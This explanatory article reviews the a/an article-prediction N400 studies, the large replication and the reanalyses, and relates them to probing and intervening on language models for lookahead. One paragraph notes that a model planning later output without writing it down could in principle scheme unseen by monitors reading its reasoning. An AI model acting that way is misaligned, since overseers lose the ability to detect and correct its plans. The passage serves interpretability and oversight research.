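# What the failed replication of the a/an prediction effect teaches about detecting lookahead in language models

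## How the word before a noun can test for prediction

The sentence "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a kite" could end with "an airplane" instead and still make sense, but few people would finish it that way. Psychologists of language use sentences like this one to test whether readers have "kite" in mind before they reach the word. Researchers who study the inner workings of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now similarly ask whether a model that writes "a kite" had already represented the noun when it wrote "a".

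The article before a noun looks like a good place to test for prediction, because English speakers use "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound, so the right form depends on the word that follows. DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005), in *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity*, reported that readers' brains respond to the article according to the noun they expect. Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, repeated the experiment in nine laboratories and found no statistically significant effect at the article. The debate that followed was about human readers, but it made people spell out what would count as evidence of prediction, and some experiments on language models now also use "a" and "an".

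### The N400, and why the noun is ambiguous

The human evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp to measure small voltages from very large groups of neurons. EEG is very good at timing brain activity but poor at locating it. An experimenter shows a sentence one word at a time, records the voltage after each word, and averages over many sentences and readers until the response to a word stands out from the background noise.

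One part of that response is the N400, a negative deflection that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard first reported it in 1980, after comparing sensible sentences ("He takes his coffee with cream and sugar") with sentences that ended absurdly ("cream and dog"). The absurd endings produced a large N400. Researchers later found that every word produces an N400, whether read, heard or signed, and that the N400 is smaller when the word is easier to process in its context.

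On a common interpretation, the N400 reflects how much of a word's content still has to become active when the word arrives, and a broken expectation adds little of its own. A comparison in *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) supports this interpretation over reading the N400 as a signal of surprise. "The bill was due at the end of the hour" breaks a strong expectation of "month", whereas a sentence about a man who forgot "the key" breaks no particular expectation, because he could have forgotten anything. The two unlikely endings produce N400s of similar size.

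Researchers measure how expected a word is by giving a separate group of people the beginning of the sentence and asking them to continue it. The share who continue with a given word is that word's cloze probability. After "fly", 86% of people in the 2005 study continued with "a"; after "fly a", 89% continued with "kite". For nouns, the N400 gets smaller as cloze probability rises, and DeLong and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of about −0.9 between the two.

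Cloze probability describes a group, though, and doesn't show how any one reader predicts. *What do we mean by prediction in language comprehension?* (Kuperberg and Jaeger, 2015) gives the example of a sentence that 55% of people continue with one word, 25% with a second and 20% with a third. The same percentages could arise if each reader expects all three words at once, in roughly those strengths, or if each reader expects a single word and moves to the next candidate when that word turns out to be wrong.

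Two accounts could explain why the N400 is small at "kite". On the pre-activation account, the context activates the word, or some of its features, before it appears, so less work remains when it does. On the integration account, the reader waits for the word and then fits it into the sentence, which is easy for "kite" in a scene with a boy, a breeze and something to fly. Integration needs no prediction. Under both accounts, the N400 should be smaller at "kite" than at "airplane" and should shrink gradually as nouns become more likely.

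More data of the same kind would not decide between the two explanations. Ryskin and Nieuwland point out in their 2023 review, *Prediction during language comprehension*, that most measures of this sort show how a person handles new input in the light of what came before, rather than the prediction itself. Choosing the nouns carefully does not solve this problem. After "He liked lemon and sugar in his", most people expect "tea". The words "coffee" and "dog" are about equally unexpected there, yet "coffee" produces the smaller N400. A believer in pre-activation can say that readers had already activated "tea", along with everything that tea and coffee share. A sceptic can answer that "coffee" goes with "sugar", which the reader has just seen.

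Statistics can partly separate prediction from integration. In *Dissociable effects of prediction and integration during language comprehension*, Nieuwland, Barr and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the recordings from the replication's 334 readers, with the predictability of each noun and the plausibility of each sentence as separate variables. Both affected the N400, and their effects overlapped but differed in timing and in distribution over the scalp. The researchers concluded that neither account explains the N400 alone. That seems the most sensible reading of the noun data, and it means that a large effect at the noun, however often it replicates, does not show how much of the effect is due to prediction.

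Part of the disagreement is over what "prediction" means. Kuperberg and Jaeger argue that comprehension must be predictive in a minimal sense, because context can make the next word easier to process only if it has already changed the reader's state. Few people need an experiment to accept this. The stronger claim, called pre-activation, is that this change includes activating the word "kite" itself, or its meaning, grammar or sound. The a/an experiment tests the most demanding version of this claim, which is that readers pre-activate the word's sound.

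### Why "a" and "an" seem to get round the problem

The solution is to measure the response at the article, one word before the noun. When "an" appears, the reader has not yet seen the noun and so cannot be integrating it. Because "a" and "an" mean the same thing, neither should fit the context better. If "an" still produces a larger N400 than "a" after "the boy went outside to fly", the obvious explanation is that the reader already expects a noun that takes "a".

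For that to happen, several steps have to succeed in order. The context has to bring "kite" to mind. The reader has to activate the word's form as well as its meaning, at least enough to register that it begins with a consonant. That sound has to lead the reader to favour "a" as the article. If "an" appears instead, the mismatch has to produce a measurable change in voltage within about half a second.

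The experiment differed from earlier work in Spanish and Dutch by relying on sound. The earlier studies used articles and adjectives whose form depends on the grammatical gender of the coming noun, and a response to the wrong gender suggests that readers expect a noun with certain grammatical properties. A response to "an" would suggest that readers also expect a certain first sound, because only the first sound of "kite" rules out "an", not its meaning or grammar.

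"A" may be easier to read than "an" simply because it is shorter and far more common. To test for this, DeLong and colleagues included sentences that lead readers to expect a noun starting with a vowel, such as "airplane". If length or frequency caused the effect, "a" would have the advantage even in these sentences, whereas if the expected noun caused it, "an" should have the advantage. They also predicted that the N400 at the article would fall steadily as the article's own cloze probability rises. An article effect is such a change in the N400 with the cloze probability of "a" or "an". Before reporting their results, they wrote that finding no difference at the article would be "a sharp blow" to predictive accounts of language processing.

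Before the replication, many researchers thought the design had worked. Kuperberg and Jaeger, for instance, counted the result as direct evidence of pre-activation, since the brain activity comes before the predicted word. But the design had a weakness from the start, because "an" rules out "kite" only as the very next word. The boy can still fly "an old kite", so a reader who meets "an" may still expect "kite" slightly later. Nieuwland and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what their own result can show.

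### The same question inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In training, the developers adjust the model to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous amount of text.

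Language models are trained to predict one token at a time, so saying that they predict is about as uninformative as saying that human readers predict in the minimal sense. A model that gives "an" a high probability has predicted "an", but it may or may not have represented anything about the noun that follows.

Lookahead is the representation, at one token position, of a specific word or rhyme that the model will produce later. Evidence of it would be in the model's hidden states. A model consists of many layers, and at each position each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, that the next layer takes as input. These vectors are the hidden states. The computation at a later position can use hidden states from earlier positions, so something the model works out early can affect its output several words later.

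Researchers have two main ways to test a language model for lookahead. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from the model's hidden states, such as which word will come three tokens later. They can also use an intervention, which means changing the model's internal state in the middle of a run, for example by setting one component to zero, to see whether the output changes. EEG has no counterpart to intervention. An experimenter can record from a reader who may be expecting "kite" but cannot change the expected word to "airplane".

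A successful probe leaves a doubt similar to the one about the noun. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe a hypothetical model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. Probes can also detect information that a model contains but never uses. Hanna and Ameisen therefore want causal evidence before anyone claims that a model plans.

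They distinguish two kinds of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words before the planned word so that they fit it. For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may well have a representation of "Austin" by the time it has processed "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was called.

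An article is different because its form depends on the word that follows. One of their test sentences begins "Someone who handles financial records is", and the natural continuation is "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" makes the model more likely to write "an", the model has adjusted its current output to suit a later word, and the a/an rule makes that adjustment visible in a single token.

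Lookahead matters to people who monitor models for misbehaviour, partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before acting. A model that can choose a later output and arrange the earlier words to suit it, without writing any of this down, could in principle scheme without alerting anyone who sees only the text. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming next would be harmless, but it is a case small enough to check.

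### A reader receives the article, a writer has to produce it

The human and model experiments differ in where the article comes from. In the laboratory, the experimenter chooses it, and the method depends on being able to present an article the reader did not expect. A model that generates text chooses the article itself, so researchers cannot measure a reaction to an unexpected "an". Evidence of prediction must come from the choice or from the hidden states that produced it.

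A model's choice of article is hard to interpret as evidence of prediction, because the article becomes part of the context for the noun. Suppose a model writes "an" for a reason unrelated to accountants. Nouns that begin with a vowel sound then become much more likely, and "accountant" may follow for that reason. The finished phrase "an accountant" looks the same whether the noun led to the article or the article led to the noun. The closest human comparison would be a person speaking or writing, but the participants in the kite experiment were reading.

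A model can come closer to the reader's position when it scores text that somebody else has written. The program feeds in the words in order and looks up the probability the model gave each word based on the words before it. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability. If a model gave "a" the same 86% probability after "fly" that people did, the surprisal of "a" would be about 0.2 bits (in base 2). An "an" with a probability of 1% would have a surprisal of about 6.6 bits.

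Michaelov and colleagues scored sentences in this way with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and compared the results with the N400s of people who had read the same sentences. The same sentence appeared with several endings, so "On his vacation, he got some much needed" could end with "rest", "relaxation", "sun" or "airlines". GPT-3's surprisal accounted for the size of the N400 better than the alternatives they tried, which included cloze probability, plausibility ratings and measures of how similar the last word was to the words before it. They take this as support for prediction in the brain. The fit is striking, but the words they measured came at the ends of the sentences, where integration could also contribute to the N400, and a surprisal value doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

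Up to the article, a language model does the same computation whether it is scoring a text or generating one. After "the boy went outside to fly", it has the same hidden states and the same probabilities for "a" and "an" whether the next token will be generated or taken from an existing text. An experimenter can also combine the two by supplying "an" and letting the model continue, to see whether it writes "airplane" or puts an adjective before "kite".

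## The 2005 finding and the nine-laboratory replication

### From 2,560 responses to ten averages

DeLong and colleagues used 80 sentence beginnings, each with two possible continuations, such as "a kite" and "an airplane". Each reader saw only one of the two. Every pair of article and noun appeared in two different sentences, once as the more expected continuation and once as the less expected, so the expected and unexpected continuations contained the same words overall. Because none of the continuations was nonsense, readers could not learn to treat an unexpected article as a sign that the sentence would stop making sense.

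Thirty-two people read 80 sentences each at two words per second, with each word on the screen for 200 milliseconds. They answered a yes/no question after a quarter of the sentences and got 94% right on average. The cloze probabilities of the articles, which came from another 30 people, ranged from 0 to 96%.

The design yielded 32 × 80 = 2,560 brain responses to an article, of which the researchers discarded about a tenth because of eye movements and other interference. They sorted the articles into ten bins by cloze probability, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. Within each bin, they averaged the voltage between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the article, first for each reader and then across readers. At each of the 26 electrodes, they then correlated the ten resulting voltages with the bins' average cloze probabilities.

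At Cz, the electrode at the top of the head, the correlation was 0.68 for articles and 0.79 for nouns. (DeLong and colleagues print these as negative because the N400 shrinks as cloze probability rises, while Nieuwland and colleagues print them as positive because the voltage becomes less negative.) Across the scalp, the article correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.72, and the strongest ones clustered over the middle and back of the head, where the N400 is usually largest. DeLong and colleagues gave this clustering as a reason to think that they had not just found chance correlations at a few of the 26 electrodes. The clustering gives their argument some support, but neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same voltage, so a chance fluctuation would also form a cluster, though not necessarily in that place.

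They also wrote that cloze probability accounted for up to 52% of the variance at the article, which is 0.72 squared. That is the variance among ten averages, after averaging had removed most of the noise, so it is a poor guide to how well cloze probability predicts a single reader's response to a single "an".

### How much ten points can establish

A confidence interval shows how loosely ten points pin down a correlation. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, its sampling error is lopsided, and statisticians usually calculate the interval on a stretched scale that R. A. Fisher introduced:

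z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For r = 0.68, z is 0.829. The standard error on this scale is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points. For ten points, it is 1/√7, or 0.378. The 95% interval is 0.829 ± 1.96 × 0.378, which runs from 0.088 to 1.570. Converting both ends back to correlations gives 0.09 to 0.92, the interval that Nieuwland and colleagues report. The ten averages were compatible with anything from almost no relationship between cloze probability and the N400 to an almost perfect one.

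With only ten points, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). If the true correlation between the averages were 0.5, only about three experiments in ten would reach significance, and all of those would overstate the correlation. The replication's peer reviewers, whose comments appear alongside replies by Nieuwland and colleagues, also thought the method was prone to missing real effects as well as finding false ones, so they were not very surprised that the result failed to replicate.

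The bins also differed greatly in size. Nieuwland and colleagues put 37.5% of the data in the lowest bin and about 4% in the highest. In *Why the A/AN prediction effect may be hard to replicate*, Ito, Martin and Nieuwland (2017) counted 58 of the 160 items (36%) in the lowest bin and 7 in the highest. Since 16 people read each item, the lowest bin's average came from up to 928 responses and the highest bin's from up to 112. If the responses were equally noisy, the random error in the highest bin's average would be almost three times as large. The correlation still gave both bins the same weight.

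Averaging also hides differences between individual sentences. If two of the seven items in the top bin produced a small N400 for an unrelated reason, such as the word before the article, the top point would move, and the analysis would not show that two sentences had caused the shift. A few unusual readers could also shift the result undetected. This is why Ito and colleagues say that, strictly, the 2005 analysis does not support conclusions beyond the people and sentences in the experiment.

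### What DeLong and colleagues concluded, and how others used it

DeLong and colleagues argued that readers predict specific words, down to the first sound, and that they predict a word more strongly the more probable it is, even when the context only weakly favours one. They saw no reason to doubt that this holds for every word in a sentence across normal reading speeds, and they called prediction an "integral (perhaps inevitable)" part of language processing.

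The data could not establish the claim that predictions are graded in strength. Like cloze probabilities, the average voltages describe a group, and they can change smoothly even if each reader predicts "kite" either fully or not at all.

Other researchers mostly used the finding to settle the argument between pre-activation and integration. Fruchter, Linzen and colleagues (2015) cited it in support of pre-activation, which they called "the only plausible explanation" for the article effect. Nieuwland and colleagues list several influential reviews that treated it as decisive. Some theorists also cited it as evidence that people predict words by silently running the system they use for speaking, since it seemed to show that people who were only reading had activated a sound. By 2018 the 2005 paper had 766 citations, but nobody had published a direct replication of the graded result.

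### Details missing from the 2005 paper

Some details of DeLong and colleagues' method became public only after other researchers tried to replicate the study. For example, the 2005 paper doesn't mention baseline correction. EEG voltage drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to the sentence, so researchers usually take the average voltage from a short period before each word and subtract it from what follows. In March 2017, after the replicators had posted a first version of their results, DeLong told them that the laboratory had subtracted the average voltage over the 500 milliseconds before the word.

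The paper also doesn't mention filler sentences, which experimenters mix in so that participants won't notice the pattern in the sentences that matter. If every sentence contains "a" or "an" followed by a noun, a reader might start deliberately guessing the noun. DeLong, Urbach and Kutas wrote in 2017 that their experiment had included fillers and that these were plausible, but they had not mentioned any fillers when Nieuwland asked for the original materials. Ito and colleagues traced the fillers to another experiment from the same laboratory and found that many were odd, such as "Instructors evaluate grapes by giving them a test".

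These two omissions made the experiment hard to copy exactly, but a third is more relevant to whether the result was true. DeLong's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Electrophysiological explorations of linguistic pre-activation and its consequences during online sentence processing*, also analysed the 2005 recordings by treating cloze probability as a category, comparing more expected with less expected articles. According to Nieuwland and colleagues, that comparison was not significant. The 2005 paper doesn't report the test. It includes a graph, as an illustration only, in which the average responses to the two groups of articles visibly differ, and the replication's reviewers took that difference to be significant.

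Another chapter of the thesis used the same sentences with different fillers. Ito and colleagues report that the comparison between groups was significant there and the correlation was not, the reverse of the earlier result. Nobody outside the laboratory knows which analysis the researchers had planned. If a team runs two tests and can report whichever one is significant, its chance of a false positive may be close to 10% instead of 5%, depending on how often the two tests agree.

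Another experiment in the thesis presented the words faster, one every 300 milliseconds, and again found no significant correlation at the article. DeLong, Urbach and Kutas later pointed to a nearly significant correlation among the 11 most experienced readers, calculated with the noun's cloze probability instead of the article's. Ito and colleagues replied that the less experienced readers showed the opposite pattern, and that no one had explained the switch to noun probabilities. Nieuwland and colleagues count at least three unpublished data sets from the laboratory without a significant correlation. These results don't prove that the 2005 effect was a fluke, since small experiments often miss real effects. But readers who saw only the published paper had good reason to think the evidence was more consistent than it was.

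### Two small follow-ups

The first support from outside the original laboratory came from Martin, Thierry and colleagues (2013), in *Bilinguals reading in their second language do not predict upcoming words*. They tested 19 native English speakers and 19 Spanish speakers who had learned English after the age of eight. One sentence began "Since it is raining, it is better to go out with" and ended in either "an umbrella" or "a raincoat". The native speakers had a larger N400 at the unexpected article, and the Spanish speakers did not. Martin and colleagues took this to mean that people predict less in a second language.

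Martin and colleagues' experiment differed from the 2005 study in important ways, though many people read it as a replication. Participants saw most of the sentence at once and then the last few words one at a time, every 700 milliseconds, with the noun always last. This gave readers plenty of time and drew their attention to the final word, so it may have encouraged them to guess. Martin and colleagues also compared two groups of articles and did not test whether the N400 changed gradually with cloze probability. At most, they found an article effect under favourable conditions.

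Ito, Martin and Nieuwland (2017), in *How robust are prediction effects in language comprehension?*, then tried to repeat the result with adapted sentences. (This is Andrea Martin, who was not involved in the 2013 experiment.) Their first experiment, at 500 milliseconds per word, tested 23 native and 21 non-native speakers. The response to unexpected articles was 0.71 microvolts (millionths of a volt, µV) more negative, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Their second experiment, at 700 milliseconds per word, found no article effect either.

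In their later rebuttal, Ito and colleagues combined the native speakers from both experiments and estimated how much the voltage changes as an article's cloze probability rises from 0 to 100%. The estimate was 0.28 µV with a standard error of 0.23, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.73. The estimated change was smaller at the slower speed, where readers had more time to predict, but it was not significant at either speed.

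DeLong, Urbach and Kutas objected strongly, complaining among other things that more than half of the sentences were implausible. Of the 224 sentences each participant read, 120 did contain an implausible word. A recent review, *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, also suggests that readers may stop relying on articles when so many sentences are implausible. This is a reasonable objection to the experiment. Regardless, an interval from below zero to 0.73 µV cannot distinguish a modest effect from none, and a much larger experiment was already under way.

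### Nine laboratories repeat the experiment

Nieuwland and colleagues obtained the 80 original sentences from DeLong's laboratory, changed the spelling and a few words for British readers, and collected new cloze probabilities from students in Edinburgh. The new values were close to the old ones, with a median of 29% for articles, compared with 31% in 2005. Nine British laboratories then tested a total of 356 people. Excluding those with too many unusable recordings left 334, and each laboratory still had at least as many readers as the original experiment.

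The nine laboratories preregistered two analyses, publicly committing to the methods in advance. This matters with EEG because researchers can defend so many different choices of electrodes, time windows, filters and baselines that a determined search will often find a statistically significant result.

The first analysis copied the 2005 method, with ten bins and one correlation per electrode, separately for each laboratory. None of the nine laboratories found a significant article effect in the expected direction over the middle and back of the head. In most of them the correlation there went in the wrong direction, and two laboratories found a significant correlation in the wrong direction. One laboratory found a significant correlation in the right direction, but at a few electrodes on the front left of the scalp, where N400 effects are not expected. For nouns, six laboratories found the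 usual significant effect and two more came close to significance.

That three laboratories failed to get a significant result even for nouns says something about the method. The second analysis was better. It used every individual response and allowed both readers and sentences to differ, in what statisticians call a linear mixed-effects model. In simplified form:

voltage = (a + a_reader + a_sentence) + (b + b_reader + b_sentence) × cloze + noise

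The terms beginning with *a* let voltages be more negative overall for some readers and sentences than for others. Those beginning with *b* let the effect of cloze probability vary in the same way. The coefficient *b* itself is the average change in voltage as cloze probability goes from 0 to 100%. A few odd sentences are now less likely to be mistaken for a general effect, because the model counts variation between sentences as a source of uncertainty.

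The slope was 0.29 µV for articles (95% interval −0.08 to 0.67, p = 0.13) and 2.22 µV for nouns (95% interval 1.76 to 2.69). The noun effect was significant in all nine laboratories. The article slope did not differ significantly between laboratories, so there is no sign that averaging hid a real effect in a few of them.

Nieuwland and colleagues also ran the analyses with other baselines. They had planned to use no baseline for the first analysis, following the published description, and the 100 milliseconds before each word for the second. They later learned about the 500-millisecond baseline and tried that too. None of the choices produced a significant article effect.

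| Period measured | Baseline subtracted | Slope from 0 to 100% cloze (µV) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–500 ms after the noun | 100 ms | 2.22 | 1.76 to 2.69 |
| 200–500 ms after the article | 100 ms | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.67 |
| 200–500 ms after the article | 500 ms | 0.14 | −0.25 to 0.53 |
| 500–100 ms before the article | 100 ms | 0.16 | −0.07 to 0.39 |

Critics have questioned the replication because it did not include fillers. *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding* still presents the 2005 experiment as the most famous English example of an article effect, and mentions "important methodological and analytical differences" in the replication. But the usual worry is that without fillers, readers will notice the pattern and start predicting on purpose, which should have made an article effect easier to find. Nieuwland and colleagues make this argument themselves, and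 it seems right.

In four laboratories, a small programming error also made the blank screen after the article last 80 milliseconds too long. The extra time began 500 milliseconds after the article appeared, when the measurement was already over, and excluding those laboratories did not change the pattern.

### Whether the experiment could have found the effect

A null result means little if the equipment was faulty or the readers weren't paying attention. The noun effect rules out most such problems, because the same people, wearing the same electrodes, produced it in the same sentences half a second later. But it doesn't show that the experiment could detect an effect as small as 0.3 µV, since the noun effect is more than seven times that size.

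The width of the article interval implies a standard error of about 0.19 µV, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true slope of roughly 0.54 µV. Nieuwland and colleagues estimated from the 2005 graphs that the original article slope was about 1.25 µV, an effect the experiment would almost certainly have detected.

The participants clearly noticed when "a" and "an" were misused, so insensitivity to the difference does not explain the null result. After the main experiment, they read 80 short sentences, some of which had the wrong article ("David found a apple" instead of "David found an apple"). In every laboratory, nouns after the wrong article produced a more positive voltage than nouns after the correct one, from about 500 milliseconds onwards and most strongly towards the back of the head. This response, known as the P600, commonly follows grammatical errors.

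This control shows that people apply the a/an rule once they have seen both words. That rules out the possibility that the article effect was missing because readers ignored such a short word or didn't care which form it took. The control doesn't test whether readers apply the rule in advance, to a noun they only expect.

### The slope before the article appeared

The last row of the table casts the most doubt on treating 0.29 µV as a small but real effect. Nieuwland and colleagues applied the same analysis to a period from 500 to 100 milliseconds before the article and found a slope of 0.16 µV. The article could not have caused this slope, because readers had not yet seen "a" or "an" and the beginning of each sentence was identical whichever article followed.

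It can arise because different readers saw the two versions of each sentence and their brain activity differed by chance. It can also arise because the sentences themselves differed. At least one of a sentence's two articles has a high cloze probability if most people continue the sentence with "a" or "an", but both have low cloze probabilities if most people continue with "the" or "his". Comparing high-cloze with low-cloze articles therefore partly means comparing sentences that had different words before the article.

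Whatever produced the earlier slope could have continued into the period after the article, when the researchers were looking for the N400. Subtracting a longer baseline should remove more of it, and when Nieuwland and colleagues subtracted the average of the preceding 500 milliseconds, the article slope fell from 0.29 to 0.14 µV. With no baseline, the estimate was similar, at 0.135 µV, but much less precise. About half of an already small effect therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

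The reviewers were concerned that the baseline period may already contain brain activity related to prediction, since readers who predict "kite" should do so before the article arrives. This matters less than it seems for the a/an comparison, because readers of both versions have seen the same words up to that point and should have the same expectations. Subtracting that activity should therefore not, on average, remove a true difference between "a" and "an".

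Ito and colleagues found a similar slope, of 0.13 µV, before the article in their own data. They also point to a later graph of the 2005 recordings, which starts earlier than the original graph and shows that responses to expected and unexpected articles already differ before the article appears. The pre-article slopes were not significant either, and the intervals in the table overlap so much that 0.29 µV could still include a real contribution from the article. The check does show that this analysis can produce a slope of similar size where no article effect is possible.

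### Not significant, smaller than reported, or zero

Nieuwland and colleagues did not claim that the article effect doesn't exist, though people often describe the replication as showing this. Their data support some conclusions much better than others.

The estimated slope of 0.29 µV was not statistically significant. If the true slope were zero, an experiment like this one would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 13% of the time. That is too often to rule out chance, but it is no reason to believe that the slope is exactly zero. Mante Nieuwland was careful about this in comments quoted by Medical Xpress (2018), saying there was "no convincing evidence" that people predict the sound of the next word, although the pattern "did go in the expected direction".

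The evidence that the effect is smaller than DeLong and colleagues reported is much stronger. The upper end of the interval, 0.67 µV, is just over half of the original 1.25 µV. The noun effect was also smaller in the replication. Nieuwland and colleagues found a slope of 2.22 µV, and they put the original at 3.5 or 3.75 µV (they give both figures). Perhaps something about the recordings or the participants reduced all the voltages. But if the article effect had shrunk only in proportion to the noun effect, it would still have been between 0.74 and 0.79 µV, above the interval. So a general weakening of the signal can't fully explain the smaller article effect, at least if the values read from the graphs are roughly right. The replicators had asked DeLong's laboratory for more exact estimates, but it declined to provide them.

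A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the observed data. Nieuwland and colleagues compared no correlation with a correlation like the one from 2005, so their Bayes factors can favor no correlation over the original effect without showing that the effect is exactly zero. At Cz, the article data were 77 times more probable if there was no correlation, and at another electrode they were 154 times more probable. For nouns, the data at Cz were 10,725 times more probable under the original effect.

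The factor of 77 is good evidence against the effect that DeLong and colleagues reported but poor evidence against a small one, because the calculation compared only the reported effect and zero. If the true effect were a quarter of its reported size, it would be closer to zero than to the original, and the Bayes factor could strongly favour zero even though zero was wrong. The calculation also used the averaged bins, with all their weaknesses.

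A second Bayesian analysis is more useful here because it estimates the size of the effect from the individual responses. Nieuwland and colleagues started from a prior, a range of values considered likely beforehand, centred on the original 1.25 µV. Their data lowered the estimate to 0.31 µV, with a 95% range from −0.06 to 0.69. Across their article analyses, the probability that the effect was greater than zero was roughly 80 or 90%. The probability was similar for the period before readers saw the article, so this result does little to support the effect.

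The data therefore support an effect smaller than the one reported, but leave open whether it is zero. Repeating the experiment at the same size would probably not settle the question. If the true slope were 0.29 µV, only about one in three such experiments would give a significant result, even with more than 300 readers in each. Other researchers have instead reanalysed the existing recordings, and at least one of their analyses produced a significant article effect.

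## Reanalyses and the size of effect that survives

Nieuwland and colleagues put their data online before a journal had accepted their paper, so others could reanalyse them. Researchers from outside both teams soon did so and reported a significant article effect. The original laboratory later reanalysed its own recordings and also found an effect. Neither analysis found an effect as large as the 1.25 µV estimated from the 2005 graphs, and both depend on choices that the replicators had not made.

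### Surprisal instead of cloze probability

Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger (2017), in *Prediction (or not) during language processing*, changed the scale that measures how expected an article is. They replaced the cloze probability *p* with surprisal:

surprisal = log₂(1/p) = −log₂ p

Each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprisal. A fall from 50% to 25% adds as much as a fall from 1.6% to 0.8%, although the first is a change of 25 percentage points and the second is less than one. If the N400 follows surprisal, it will vary most among the unlikely articles, and a straight line against raw cloze probability will fit them badly. Studies of reading times had already given some support to surprisal. A few EEG studies had also linked it to the N400, though most had not compared it directly with raw probability.

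Yan and colleagues kept the replicators' electrodes, time window, 100-millisecond baseline and type of statistical model, but replaced cloze probability with surprisal. The article effect became significant (p = 0.015, compared with 0.13 before). The noun effect also became slightly clearer, with its *t* value (the estimate divided by its standard error) rising from 9.26 to 10.34. They saw the article effect in eight of the nine laboratories. They said this was the first analysis they had run.

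They also objected that the replication left out the 2005 filler sentences, which included 16 more uses of "a" or "an" where readers had no strong expectation. Without them, a larger share of the articles contradicted what readers expected, so readers might have learned to ignore articles. But Yan and colleagues admit that the 2005 fillers also contained many surprising words, which could have discouraged prediction in the original experiment. Since the fillers could have either helped or hindered prediction, their absence does little to explain why the results differed.

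### What "an" tells a reader about the noun

There is a puzzle about why the N400 should respond to "an" at all, since researchers usually associate it with meaning and "an" means the same as "a". Yan and colleagues suggest that the response reflects a change in which nouns the reader expects. They measure the change with a quantity called Bayesian surprise:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(noun | context, article) × log₂ [ P(noun | context, article) / P(noun | context) ]

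The sum is over every noun that could follow. Each term uses the ratio of a noun's probability after the article to its probability before the article. If the article doesn't change the reader's expectations, every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero.

Suppose a reader gives "kite" a probability of 90% and "airplane" 10%, and the noun always comes directly after the article. Then "an" has a probability of 10% and a surprisal of 3.3 bits. It also rules out "kite", which raises the probability of "airplane" from 10% to 100%, so the Bayesian surprise is also 3.3 bits. Yan and colleagues prove that surprisal and Bayesian surprise are always equal when the noun fully determines the article.

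In English the article doesn't always match the noun, because of phrases like "an old kite". Suppose a reader expects "kite" with 90% probability and "airplane" with 10%, and that an adjective gives 10% of kites "an" and 10% of airplanes "a". The probability of "an" is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, which gives a surprisal of 2.5 bits. A reader who sees "an" should now consider "kite" and "airplane" equally likely, which is a Bayesian surprise of only 0.7 bits, so most of the surprisal comes from the adjective.

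This could be a serious problem for using surprisal as a substitute. Yan and colleagues estimated from American English corpora that a noun directly follows "a" or "an" about 30% of the time in writing and 70% in speech. They found that both quantities were highly correlated across noun phrases in British and American texts. However, they used only the word before each noun phrase as context, which they warn may exaggerate the correlation. Bayesian surprise also correlated with the article's raw probability, though less strongly. So the theory gives a decent reason to try surprisal, but it doesn't show that surprisal is the right measure for these 80 sentences.

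### How fragile the surprisal result is

The significant result depends on the baseline. The p-value was 0.047 with a 200-millisecond baseline and 0.277 with the 500-millisecond baseline that DeLong's laboratory had used in 2005. Keeping the 100-millisecond baseline but filtering out slow voltage drifts gave a p-value of 0.15. Yan and colleagues report all of these in a footnote.

In their published reply, Nieuwland and colleagues applied the surprisal analysis to the period before the article appeared and found a nearly significant effect there too (p = 0.058, compared with 0.18 using raw cloze probability). Changing to surprisal thus strengthened both the supposed article effect and an effect that must be spurious.

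They traced part of the trouble to the 20% of articles that nobody had produced in the cloze test. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Yan and colleagues used a standard fix that adds one imaginary response to each count. The replicators had collected article responses from 44 people, so on the raw scale, an article that two people produced is only 4.5 percentage points above one that nobody produced. After the fix, the counts are 3 and 1, a difference of 1.6 bits on a scale about 5.5 bits long. The gap grows from less than a twentieth of the scale to more than a quarter.

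Luck strongly affects such small counts. If an article's true probability were 2%, there would be a 41% chance that none of the 44 people produced it. Yan and colleagues recognised the problem and recommended collecting many more responses, perhaps thousands per sentence. But it is still awkward that the result relies so heavily on the least accurate measurements. When Nieuwland and colleagues removed the zero-cloze articles, the slope reversed, and more expected articles produced a more negative voltage.

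They also found that surprisal did not consistently give higher *t* values across the nine laboratories, or in a separate set of recordings from 124 people. They pointed out that a change from p = 0.13 to p = 0.015 can look like a reversal even when the two analyses fit the data almost equally well.

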